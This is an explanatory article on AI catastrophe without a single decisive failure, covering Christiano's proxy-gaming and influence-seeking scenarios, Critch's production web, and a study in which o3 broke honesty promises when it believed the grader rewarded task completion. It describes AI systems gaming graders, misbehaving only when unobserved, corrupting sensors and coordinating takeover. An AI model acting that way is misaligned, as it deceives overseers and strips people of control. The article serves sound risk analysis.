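# AI catastrophe without a single decisive failure, and the coordination and standards proposed against it

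## What does it mean for an AI catastrophe to have no single decisive failure?

Some researchers think artificial intelligence could end human civilisation, or leave people alive but permanently without a say in their own future. The best-known scenario is a sudden takeover. A company trains an AI system far more capable than its predecessors, the system pursues a goal its makers never intended, and within weeks it controls enough computers, money and weapons that nobody can switch it off. An investigator could name the system, the company and roughly the week when things went wrong.

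Other researchers describe a slower catastrophe, in which firms hand more and more of their management to AI because rivals that do so are cheaper and faster. Governments do the same with administration and defence. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it, and many products get better, but eventually people cannot reverse the change even if they want to. A post for the research organisation Convergence Analysis quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as saying that in such a world there "may not be any discrete point" at which people agree that things have gone wrong.

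The takeover is a failure of *intent alignment*, an AI system's property of trying to do what its user or developer wants. In the slower story, every system might have that property, and the trouble comes from many parties acting at once. These parties are the *frontier developers*, companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, and the firms and governments that use those models as *AI agents*, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision.

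### Does a catastrophe need a moment?

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three forms: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which survivors can never rebuild, and permanent disempowerment. Disempowered people might be numerous, healthy and rich, but they would have lost all meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way to regain it.

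Ord also holds that an existential catastrophe is "a single decisive event" and "the decisive moment of human history". The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, takes this passage as the clearest statement of the conventional view. Ord's decisive moment need not be violent, because he also counts slow disasters and dates them by their point of no return. If emissions this century made a ruinous climate unavoidable, the catastrophe would fall in this century even if the ruin came later. The decisive moment can also go unnoticed. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a dictatorship that AI has made impossible to overthrow, while everyone outside its inner circle still reasonably hopes for liberation. Intuitively, the catastrophe there is the takeover, and a later discovery of the truth would only be evidence of it.

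A gradual loss of humanity's prospects is a harder case for Ord, but one of the definitions Greaves considers covers it. On that definition, an existential catastrophe occurs between two times if the expected value of humanity's future (its value averaged over the possible futures, weighted by their objective chances) falls by a large fraction between them. Greaves suggests 90% but also regards 50% as reasonable. The two times can be any distance apart. Suppose the expected value drops each year by 2% of its starting level, for thirty years. The total loss is 60%, so under the 50% threshold a catastrophe occurs over the thirty years, although none occurs within any single year.

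### The decisive and accumulative hypotheses

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about AI catastrophe. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, the risk lies in "abrupt large-scale events" that cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. The usual argument for it starts from the idea that very different goals call for similar means. A highly capable system could better achieve almost any objective, even making paperclips, by acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, and people would be in its way.

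Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, the risk comes from "a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions" that gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gases, where individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total. Disruptions such as disinformation, insecure devices, surveillance and lost jobs are usually treated as AI ethics issues.

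The accumulative pathway still ends with a triggering event, but the trigger may be small enough that a healthier society would have absorbed it, so it explains little of the collapse. *Gradual disempowerment*, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, needs no such trigger and can run to completion without any collapse, while the economy grows. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats both as a single new class of gradual scenarios, in contrast to sudden takeover. That grouping is reasonable for some purposes, but the difference matters a good deal when estimating probabilities.

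The hypotheses are also compatible. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a slow trajectory may contain recognisable incidents, and that its accumulated effects may contribute to a later catastrophe. A society that can no longer agree on facts, for example, would presumably be worse at handling an attempted takeover.

### Slow is different from distributed

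A catastrophe is gradual if it happens slowly and distributed if it takes many actors to cause. Either property can occur without the other, but they are easy to confuse because the best-known slow scenarios are also distributed.

The 2010 "flash crash" is a small real example of a fast failure with distributed causes. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes trading algorithms from a variety of companies interacting in a way that took over a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. No single algorithm caused the crash. People reversed the damage afterwards, which they could not do after a war. If rival states connect their automated defences to sensors watching the other side, one system's precaution can trigger the other's, and the exchange can escalate before any commander has made a decision.

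The opposite combination is also possible. O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues mapped failure scenarios for a project at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme. In one scenario, a leading technology company or a state uses AI to build up its own power until it effectively controls the world. That could take years, and everyone would know who was doing it.

| | One main actor | Many actors, none decisive |
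|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | A misaligned AI seizes control within weeks | Linked automated defences start a war within hours |
| **Slow** | One company or state gathers power through AI over years | Firms and governments hand control to AI over decades, or small harms weaken society until a shock brings it down |

Other classifications also treat the two properties separately. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the number of agents behind a harm as a separate dimension and lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines systemic risks as those that no single actor intended and for which responsibility is diffuse, then divides them into decisive and accumulative risks.

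Whether a group of AIs counts as one actor depends partly on the definition. O'Connell and colleagues count any number of AI systems as one if they all pursue the same goal, so a million copies of one model could belong in the left-hand column. They also doubt that the right-hand column can last. They argue that rivals cooperate only while each has some skill or resource the other lacks. An AI that improves faster than its rivals could acquire every skill, would gain nothing by cooperating, and would end up dominant. The argument, which they call preliminary, depends on AI capability growing more or less without limit and at unequal speeds. Even if they are right about the long run, many AIs could do permanent damage before one became dominant. Their map includes a war between AIs that wrecks the infrastructure supply chains depend on.

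### Misuse, accident and structure

When no single actor causes a harm, the usual ways of assigning blame do not help much. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that analysts tended to sort AI risks into *misuse*, where a person uses a system unethically and often maliciously, and *accident*, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both categories focus on the last step in the causal chain. The paper added a third category, *structural risk*, which comes from the situation the actors are in.

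Their example is the railways of 1914. On one prominent reading of the First World War, interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but on this reading they made war more likely even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them.

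One way to test whether a risk is structural is to ask what would happen if the person or system nearest to the harm behaved better. If the danger would largely disappear, it comes from misuse or accident. If someone or something else would soon produce a similar result, the cause is structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

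A single event can fall under more than one heading. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive and feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. Better engineering might have helped, and so might working conditions in which caution did not threaten the project.

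Structural risks are hard to reduce because they often involve a *collective action problem*, in which everyone would benefit if all showed restraint, but each party can gain by abandoning it. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, said the United States would probably turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from their speed. An adversary can reason the same way. Frontier developers may face a similar problem if a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others.

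Remedies therefore have to change the behaviour of many actors together. Laws and treaties can do this, and so can *technical standards*, which are written specifications that organisations share for how to build, test, manage or connect systems. Standards can cover something as basic as the definition of a term. ISO 31000, an international standard on risk management, defines risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", a definition Kasirzadeh quotes.

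### Who is accountable?

Critch and Russell approach the same territory by asking who answers for a harm. They borrow a method from safety engineering, in which an analyst starts from the outcome to avoid and splits its possible causes with questions that leave no gaps. For harm from AI at the scale of a whole society, their questions run in this order:

1. Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is type 1, *diffusion of responsibility*.
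2. Did the creators expect a major effect on society? If not, it is type 2, "bigger than expected", like a research prototype that someone repurposes.
3. Did they expect a substantial risk? If not, it is type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, it is type 4, *wilful indifference*, where harm is a side effect of seeking profit or influence.
5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is type 5, criminal weaponisation, and if so it is type 6, state weaponisation.

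Critch and Russell's tree classifies every case, but that alone does not make it useful. They concede that one could also sort harms exhaustively by whether they fell on a prime-numbered day of the month. The tree is useful because of type 1, which covers cases where dozens of organisations have each built a part for their own purposes. The later questions all concern what the creators expected or intended, and in these cases they may have no answer.

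One of Critch and Russell's stories shows how this could happen on a modest scale. Scientists release a free algorithm that predicts facts about people from public data. Employers use it to screen out applicants who seem likely to be arrested. The rejected applicants are more often unemployed, and some of them steal to get by. Police use the same algorithm, which leads them to suspect the unemployed, and each publicised arrest makes the next prediction about that person less favourable. The scientists, employers and police each do something limited, but together they shut a group of innocent people out of work. Critch and Russell argue that all of humanity could lose power in a similar way. Their main example is a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another and come to need no people.

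The tree does not sort catastrophes by speed. The flash crash and the production web are both type 1, although the production web takes years to form. The answer to the tree's first question also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. If five companies race to release systems that each knows to be dangerous, the industry as a whole looks like type 1, while any one company looks like type 4. A regulator could reasonably act on both descriptions.

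### How much risk lies outside acute catastrophes?

Sienicki and Sienicki give a way to count the cases that have no disaster in them. Let $C$ be an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, such as a war or a collapse of infrastructure, and let $E$ be the event that humanity reaches at least one of the three permanent endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Then

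$$P(E) = p_{\text{cat}}\,(1 - Q_{\text{cat}}) + P(E \text{ without } C)$$

$P(E)$ is the total probability of an existential outcome over the assessment period, and $p_{\text{cat}}$ is the probability that the catastrophe $C$ happens. $Q_{\text{cat}}$ is the probability that humanity avoids all three endpoints if $C$ happens, so $1 - Q_{\text{cat}}$ is the probability that humanity reaches one of them in that case. The last term is the probability that humanity reaches an endpoint without $C$ happening. The equation follows from the rules of probability and requires no assumptions about causes.

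Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimates, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Let $p_{\text{cat}} = 0.10$, $Q_{\text{cat}} = 0.90$, and the last term be 0.03. The first part is then 0.10 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.01, and the total is 0.04. An analyst who counted only acute catastrophes would report a risk of 1% when the true figure was 4%. Preventing every acute catastrophe would still leave a risk of at least 3%, and better recovery plans that raised $Q_{\text{cat}}$ from 0.90 to 0.99 would only reduce the total to 3.1%.

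Both parts of the equation can include gradual scenarios. Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway ends in a collapse, so it belongs mostly in the first part, where it would lower $Q_{\text{cat}}$. If years of small harms cut the chance of recovery from 0.90 to 0.60, the first part would rise from 0.01 to 0.04 with no change in how often catastrophes occur. Gradual disempowerment is the main candidate for the second part.

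The size of that second part depends on permanence, a demanding condition. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people who hand decisions to machines are not disempowered while they can still replace the systems, revise their objectives or take the authority back. Anyone who puts the figure at 3%, or at any other value well above zero, needs to explain how people would permanently lose all of those options.

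## How could pursuing measurable goals take society off course?

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described one way people could lose those options without anyone seizing them. In Part I of the post, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and the results drift away from what people wanted. In Part II, some AI systems try to expand their own influence, which ends in a sudden breakdown. Christiano meant both parts as accounts of what happens if developers fail at intent alignment, but he wrote in the post's comments that his median expectation was for people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

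### Getting what can be measured

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many persuasion strategies and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob figure out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help worked. Christiano gives similar examples. Raising people's reported life satisfaction may not help them live good lives, and increasing their wealth on paper may not give them more control over resources.

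Institutions already tend to pursue what they can measure. Machine learning would strengthen this tendency, because it can search an enormous number of strategies for the ones that score best. Where a goal is hard to measure, people would use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in, such as the number of reported crimes as a measure of safety. Christiano expects that improving a proxy will serve the real goal for a while and then stop doing so.

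Companies use profit as a proxy for value to their customers. Eventually the most profitable strategies mostly consist of manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors in these companies sometimes try to use their returns to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact. Police forces reduce complaints and increase the public's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their own failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens. Legislators make their laws seem to address real problems, eventually by undermining people's ability to perceive those problems.

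The investors and legislators matter most for whether the loss is permanent. Owners and voters would normally correct a company or a police force, but in these examples they no longer know that anything needs correcting.

At first people would keep up by improving measures that had gone wrong and banning the worst abuses. For example, a city that catches its police suppressing complaints might commission an independent survey of crime victims. The survey is a better proxy, but it gives the police a reason to influence the answers, so someone has to watch for that too. A technical safety standard can become a target in the same way. Christiano argues that as society grows more complicated, people can no longer design these repairs by reasoning about them. They have to automate the search for repairs, and that search needs a measurable goal of its own. Large-scale reforms eventually meet resistance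 from millions of systems that are each optimising something simple.

Many people would sense that something was wrong but disagree about what. Populist movements might push for reform in the wrong places. A state that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. Intellectuals would have real grounds to doubt that things were going badly, because people would be getting richer for a while and the loss of control would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

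In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano compared humanity in this situation to a very rich person who gives subordinates instructions, sees nothing happen, and can never work out whom to hold accountable. He gave two reasons why people could not simply take the work back from AI systems. No other way of doing it would be nearly as efficient, so opting out might be "a very hard coordination problem". And if ten billion people had delegated their work to a hundred billion human-level AI systems, those systems could stop them from taking it back.

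### Selecting on a flawed score

A small calculation makes the idea of proxies coming apart more precise. Suppose a decision-maker chooses among 1,000 options. Each option has a true value $V$ and some amount of gaming $G$, which raises its score without making it any better. The decision-maker sees only the score

$$S = V + G$$

and picks the highest. Let $V$ and $G$ be independent and normally distributed, each with an average of zero, and write $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_G$ for their standard deviations. The expected true value of an option that scores $s$ is then

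$$E[V \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_G^2}$$

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true value.

On average, the highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_G$ are both 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the winner scores about 4.6. Half the variance comes from true value, so the winner's true value is about 2.3. If $\sigma_G$ is 3 instead, the standard deviation is √10, or about 3.16, and the winner scores about 10.2. Only a tenth of the variance then comes from true value, so the winner's true value is about 1.0. Raising $\sigma_G$ from 1 to 3 therefore more than doubles the winning score but reduces the real benefit by more than half.

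Searching more options only partly compensates for more gaming. With a million options and $\sigma_G$ still at 3, the winner is worth about 1.5, less than the 2.3 that a thousand options gave when gaming was milder. Christiano worries that machine learning would both search far more strategies and open up new ways to game the score.

So far this is a disappointment rather than a catastrophe, because even the gamed winner beats the average option, which is worth zero. Society ends up worse off in absolute terms only if gaming does damage. Suppose each point of gaming also destroys 0.2 points of value. When $\sigma_G$ is 1, the winner contains about 2.3 points of gaming and is worth about 1.8 after the damage. When $\sigma_G$ is 3, it contains about 9.2 points of gaming and is worth about −0.8, so the decision-maker would have done better to pick at random. Christiano's examples mostly do damage,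 since extortion and coercion have victims. How badly Part I ends therefore depends on how much harm the gaming does and whether people can see the harm in time to change the score.

### Systems that seek influence

The systems in Part I pursue the wrong measure but have no further aim. Part II adds systems with aims of their own. Training generates a huge number of possible behaviors for an AI and keeps those that perform well. An AI that wanted influence for its own purposes would have good reason to perform well, because developers deploy and trust the systems that do. Its scores might match those of an AI that only wanted to do the job.

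Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. One reason for concern is that many different goals would lead an AI to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. However, because training changes a system gradually, the system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. But if it still understood the goal imperfectly at that point, a little more influence-seeking could improve its score as much as a slightly better understanding of the goal. Christiano found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

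Removing influence-seeking behavior from AI systems would be difficult. If people give more power to systems that seem honest and straightforward, then seeming that way becomes the best way to gain power. Anyone trying to suppress the behavior also has to understand more than the system they are trying to catch. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, only other AI systems could do this, and the same selection pressure would apply to them. The problem doesn't depend on the details of neural networks. Engineers who kept tweaking an automated company until its results improved could select for influence-seeking without training a single large model.

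Christiano's later talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* explained why punishing small failures might not help. If an AI disables a server and its developers give that behaviour a low reward, the AI might learn not to misbehave, or it might learn to misbehave only when nobody will be able to give it a low reward afterwards. Both lessons fit the training data, and Christiano thought it unclear which one training would produce. Developers who saw minor incidents stop would therefore not know whether they had fixed the problem.

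The 2019 post expects some incidents along the way. An automated company might steal its customers' money, or an automated police system might start seizing resources to prevent its own decommissioning. But society keeps growing more dependent on automation, until it could not recover from a *correlated automation failure*, in which many automated systems fail together. The trigger might be a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems malfunction, the disturbance pushes others outside the conditions they were trained for, and people panic, which makes things worse. Influence-seeking systems then gain less by cooperating with existing institutions and more by securing their position in whatever comes next.

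The talk compares this to a revolt or a coup. While people are in control, any AI that rebels alone will lose, because other AI systems will oppose it or report it. But if many others seem likely to join, each system does better by joining. The systems don't need to plot together beforehand if they share the same flaw and react to the same opportunity.

Part II includes a breakdown, probably a fast and destructive one, but no single error causes it. Many organisations built the systems, and many others chose to depend on them. As in Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway, a less dependent society might have survived the same shock. In Christiano's version, however, people would also face many capable, influence-seeking systems after the collapse and probably could not get rid of them. He also allows for a bloodless version, in which military leaders issue an order and the automated forces ignore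 it.

### A careful society that fails anyway

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) imagines a competent society that builds better measures, but they still fall short of what people want. The failure is "outer" because the fault lies in these measures. The AI systems have no hidden agenda and keep trying to make things look good by the measures people trained them on. Christiano deliberately made alignment harder than he expected, society more competent and the outcome worse, placing the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each.

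AI first runs factories, warehouses and investment funds, and designs weapons. Soon nobody can judge a factory design or an investment argument on its merits, so people judge by results, checking whether products sell, account balances rise and cities survive simulated wars. Some early results turn out to be fake. An AI financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. In a war game, defending drones let a city fall while corrupted communications make everything there look fine.

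People fix each of these problems. They penalise fraud discovered later, audit the auditors, and add backup cameras in case some are corrupted. Once drones can steal and kidnap without being traced, new regulations and surveillance succeed in making somebody answerable for every attack. Meanwhile people are healthier, better educated and mostly happy.

Machines built all of these safeguards and now maintain them, and the machines' only real goal is that no problem ever gets reported. Some AI watchdogs still raise alarms, but people can no longer tell which are real. Any country that stopped alone to investigate would become militarily irrelevant. Eventually the system for detecting problems fails, and no report shows it. Machines destroy or corrupt the sensors, seize data centres and replace the training data with endless good news. They stop or kill the people who try to intervene.

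Catching one mistake just before the end would not have helped, because by then nobody could have built better sensors. People can improve their measures only by anticipating new problems, which takes time, and the automated economy has been changing too fast for them to keep up. The story therefore depends heavily on pace. It runs for about three years from the point where the world becomes "kind of weird", and Christiano guessed that the real figure would be between 3 and 30. He thought a much slower transition would be significantly less scary, because people would have time to solve the problems. He also doubted that society would be this competent and unified, and found it likely that AI would be openly committing fraud while institutions broke down. That would be worse to live through, but the failures would be visible. Critch tells a similar story but puts more of the blame on how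 the actors interact and less on the machines.

### Does training reward pleasing the grader?

Christiano's posts are thought experiments, but researchers can now test one of their assumptions. In *reinforcement learning*, an AI model attempts tasks, a grader (often automated) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader rewards what the developer intended, a model whose goal is to satisfy the grader behaves exactly like one whose goal is to do what the developer intended. To distinguish the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

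Researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. No document was meant to show an AI acting on these preferences, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. Any difference in behaviour between the two copies would measure how much the grader's preferences influenced the model compared with its developer's.

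In the team's earlier attempts, models that had read about only one authority's taste tended to assume that the others shared it. Contrasting two authorities' tastes solved this problem. To test the method, the team built three models, each designed to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time.

They then applied it to saved stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to either keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to finish a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

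The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. When they led it to believe that the grader valued honesty, it nearly stopped lying. A developer who tested this model and found it honest might have learned only what the model thought the test rewarded.

The same trend appeared in trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its preferences among the other authorities changed less. With a different model, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the normal version and 86 in a version trained to cheat on tests.

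The effect may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The amount and variety of training might explain the difference. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with computing power held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward by working out what the grader wants, over tricks that work on only one kind of test. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis, because in it reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training was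 diverse enough.

These experiments support the first step of Christiano's argument by showing that optimising against a measurable proxy can produce a system that follows the proxy even when it has learned that its developer wants something else. They are much weaker evidence about whole societies. Højmark and colleagues could inspect the grader and compare the model with earlier versions of itself, while Part I requires that people lose this kind of ability across most important institutions. Companies and police forces also don't learn the way models do. Tan (2026) argues in *The sterile society* that competition selects for whoever pursues proxies most efficiently and that modern technology intensifies the process, but this is a perspective article, not an experiment.

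The experiments also do not show which part of the 2019 post is closer to the truth. A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake, as in Part I, or as a way to gain influence later, as in Part II. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking, because the model's behavior looks the same in both cases while it is being graded.

### Would machines take control by force?

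In a comment on the 2019 post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that Christiano's phrasing "systematically misleads readers" into thinking that no robot armies seize control of the world. He pointed to a Vox article that had described Part I as a story about human irrelevance. Shulman argued that by the time people lost control, every army that mattered would be robotic, so AI systems in conflict with humanity would command a force humanity could not defeat.

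Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication about the end state and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He said that controlling the military was a central example of what he meant by influence. But he expected failure to come before machines could defeat a united humanity in open war, because there would be easier ways for people to lose.

Christiano conceded less about Part I. He argued that developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for example by rewarding actions that lead to videos people find acceptable, and that the videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong. Shulman replied that Christiano himself had described how such a system might tamper with the cameras. Christiano thought this would happen late, because most routes to tampering pass through stages that a weaker AI could recognise. Still, he accepted that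 a robot takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year. He wrote that "Part I is misleading" in that sense, since the slow period might look very brief to an onlooker. He had focused on it because it contained the last moments when people could have acted.

On this reading, the two kinds of catastrophe are partly stages of one process. People gradually lose control through many decisions, and armed machines then make the loss permanent.

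Shulman also doubted that the middle stage could last, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as the manipulation of social media users for clicks. If they had lost the power to reverse such harms, they would soon lose nearly everything else. Shulman could imagine one exception, a divided world such as one in which AI systems had taken over the United States and China while Japan's robot army still answered to people. The argument depends on whether people could recognise good help from AI. It is persuasive if AI systems can explain hidden problems in terms that people can check. It fails in the 2021 story, where one set of AI auditors always finds no problem and a more sceptical set always finds one that it cannot demonstrate.

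### Christiano's view in 2026

In November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, "'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...", November 2026). The reasoning, familiar from 2019, is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

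The timescale is now much shorter. In the 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano put the chance that AI could do most of what people do much faster at 5% to 10% within ten years, about 25% within twenty and 50% within forty. Changes in his estimate of the danger are harder to judge, because one estimate was given only as "high". In 2021 he thought that the risk of failing to align AI made humanity's future 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

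Christiano's warning about takeover is compatible with the post's opening, which rejected the usual picture of one, because the post made an exception for fast AI progress. Its scenario assumed that AI would spread fairly widely before anything went badly wrong. With fast enough progress, Christiano wrote, his expectations would look more like the stereotype, and the same basic problems would occur inside an AI lab instead of across the world. He also uses "takeover" broadly. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, it is shorthand for total human disempowerment, including by many AI systems that turn on people at the same time.

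The 2026 statement therefore fits Part II better than Part I. Three years is very little time for companies, police forces and legislatures to drift from their purposes through a series of failed fixes, but it could be enough for developers to train and deploy a generation of models that share a tendency to game their grading. If that is the main danger, institutional reforms that take a decade would come too late to prevent it.

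## How could competition remove people from control?

Christiano thinks most of the danger comes from what training produces, while Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks more of it comes from the market where firms use AI. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch tells several versions of the *production web* story, in which automated companies stop needing people.

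### The production web, step by step

Version 1a begins with a new algorithm that combines language processing and planning. Competing technology firms use it to build "management assistant" software, which analyzes a company's cash flows, communications and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them and even help resolve conflicts. The software spreads through nearly every industry, replacing managers at various levels and sometimes chief executives. Companies that keep people in charge of most decisions begin to fall behind.

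The mostly automated companies negotiate faster and handle more deals, and over time they form a small economy, trading among themselves. The group includes materials, property, construction and utility companies, and manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can operate without input from outside companies. One of them develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the entire workforce at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

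Each company seems to be maximising production in its industry, but it is actually guided by a large, opaque set of parameters that its developers tuned for productive business practices when the software was new. Banks run by people are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the payment records that might have shown them how the companies work. Antitrust law offers no remedy because it depends on consumers being worse off, and they are getting plenty of cheap goods. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

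By the time people agree that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the facilities are well defended and everyone depends on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to appease anyone, so less and less of their activity benefits people. They gradually use up or destroy resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans die out.

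### Different steps, same result

Critch then changes the details of the story without changing its direction.

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First jobs to go** | Management | Engineering | Management |
| **Payments** | Companies abandon banks for digital currencies | As in 1a | Some banks automate to keep up |
| **Regulators** | Lose the paper trail | As in 1a | Demand detailed reports, then relax the rules |
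| **Ending** | Human extinction | Human extinction | Human extinction |

Version 1c is the most informative, because in it institutions respond sensibly and still fail. Governments require the companies and their banks to explain how their spending will benefit society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries do the same or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that shutting the companies down would mean civil war against them and everyone who depends on them.

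Critch calls what the versions share a *robust agent-agnostic process* and illustrates it with a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is *robust* because the group keeps going if someone gets distracted and wanders off, and that person will try to rejoin it. It is *agent-agnostic* because whoever is at the front chooses the route and the rest follow, and different people can be at the front at different times. Likewise, the outcome of the production web does not depend on whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, or on which firm outpaces the regulators.

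Putting a person in the loop may not change such a process either. In another of Critch's stories, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons. In one version, the system retaliates automatically. In the other, officials read its output and have public instructions to retaliate if it reports an attack. A malfunction starts the same catastrophic war in both versions.

### How competition keeps the process going

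Critch suggests that a robust process probably has a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. In the production web, that mechanism is competition. A company that keeps slower, more expensive people in its decision-making has to charge more or deliver later, so it loses customers until it automates or shrinks. Automation then resumes spreading, even if nobody intended it to.

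Action against a single firm may therefore achieve little. Suppose ten automated companies each hold a tenth of a market and a regulator closes one. If the other nine split its customers evenly, each ends up with about 11%, and machines still run the whole market. Aligning one company's AI has a similar limit. If the AI's concern for human interests raises prices or slows down deals, customers will move to less careful rivals. This limit doesn't apply if every firm's AI is aligned at once.

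Critch notes that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going to the restaurant than to talk one walker out of it. In an economy, this would mean reducing competitive pressure on all firms to a tolerable level and giving them more cooperative ways to deal with one another. Critch sees this as complementing the alignment of individual systems, and concedes that what counts as "tolerable" still needs to be worked out.

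Parts of the idea are older. Stuart Armstrong and others had described AI developers cutting safety standards to keep up with one another, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* is about societies that get stuck in bad arrangements. Critch also counts Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risk as a forerunner, but thinks they paid little attention to the control loops behind it. The closest match is Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which imagines a car-battery company that replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with machines. An automated investment fund then becomes its owner, and the company sells batteries only for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms.

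### How fast could automated firms take over?

Suppose automated firms start with a market share of $s_0$ and grow at a yearly rate $a$, while all other firms grow at rate $b$. After $t$ years, the automated firms' share $s_t$ satisfies

$$\frac{s_t}{1-s_t} = \frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\left(\frac{1+a}{1+b}\right)^t$$

If automated businesses start with 1% of the market, the ratio of automated to other business is 1 to 99, and they reach half the market when that ratio has grown 99-fold. This takes about 163 years if automated businesses grow 8% a year and the others grow 5%. If automated businesses grow 30% a year instead, it takes between 21 and 22 years. Going from half the market to 99% takes the same time again.

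The formula assumes that no firm switches from one group to the other, but in Critch's story most firms do. If 5% of the remaining human-managed business also automates each year in the slow case, automated firms reach half the market in about 12 years instead of 163. Imitation can therefore matter much more than a difference in growth rates.

Regulation that capped automation would slow this down, as would customers who pay extra to deal with people. Market saturation is another limit. In the fast case, automated firms would be about 280 times their original size when they reached half the market, and the whole market would have grown more than fivefold. Either people would have to buy more than five times as much, or the automated firms would have to buy from one another, which the production web depends on.

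### Would automated firms stop serving people?

An automated economy could still serve its companies' shareholders and customers well. The weakest step in the story is the one from such an economy to companies that serve neither group.
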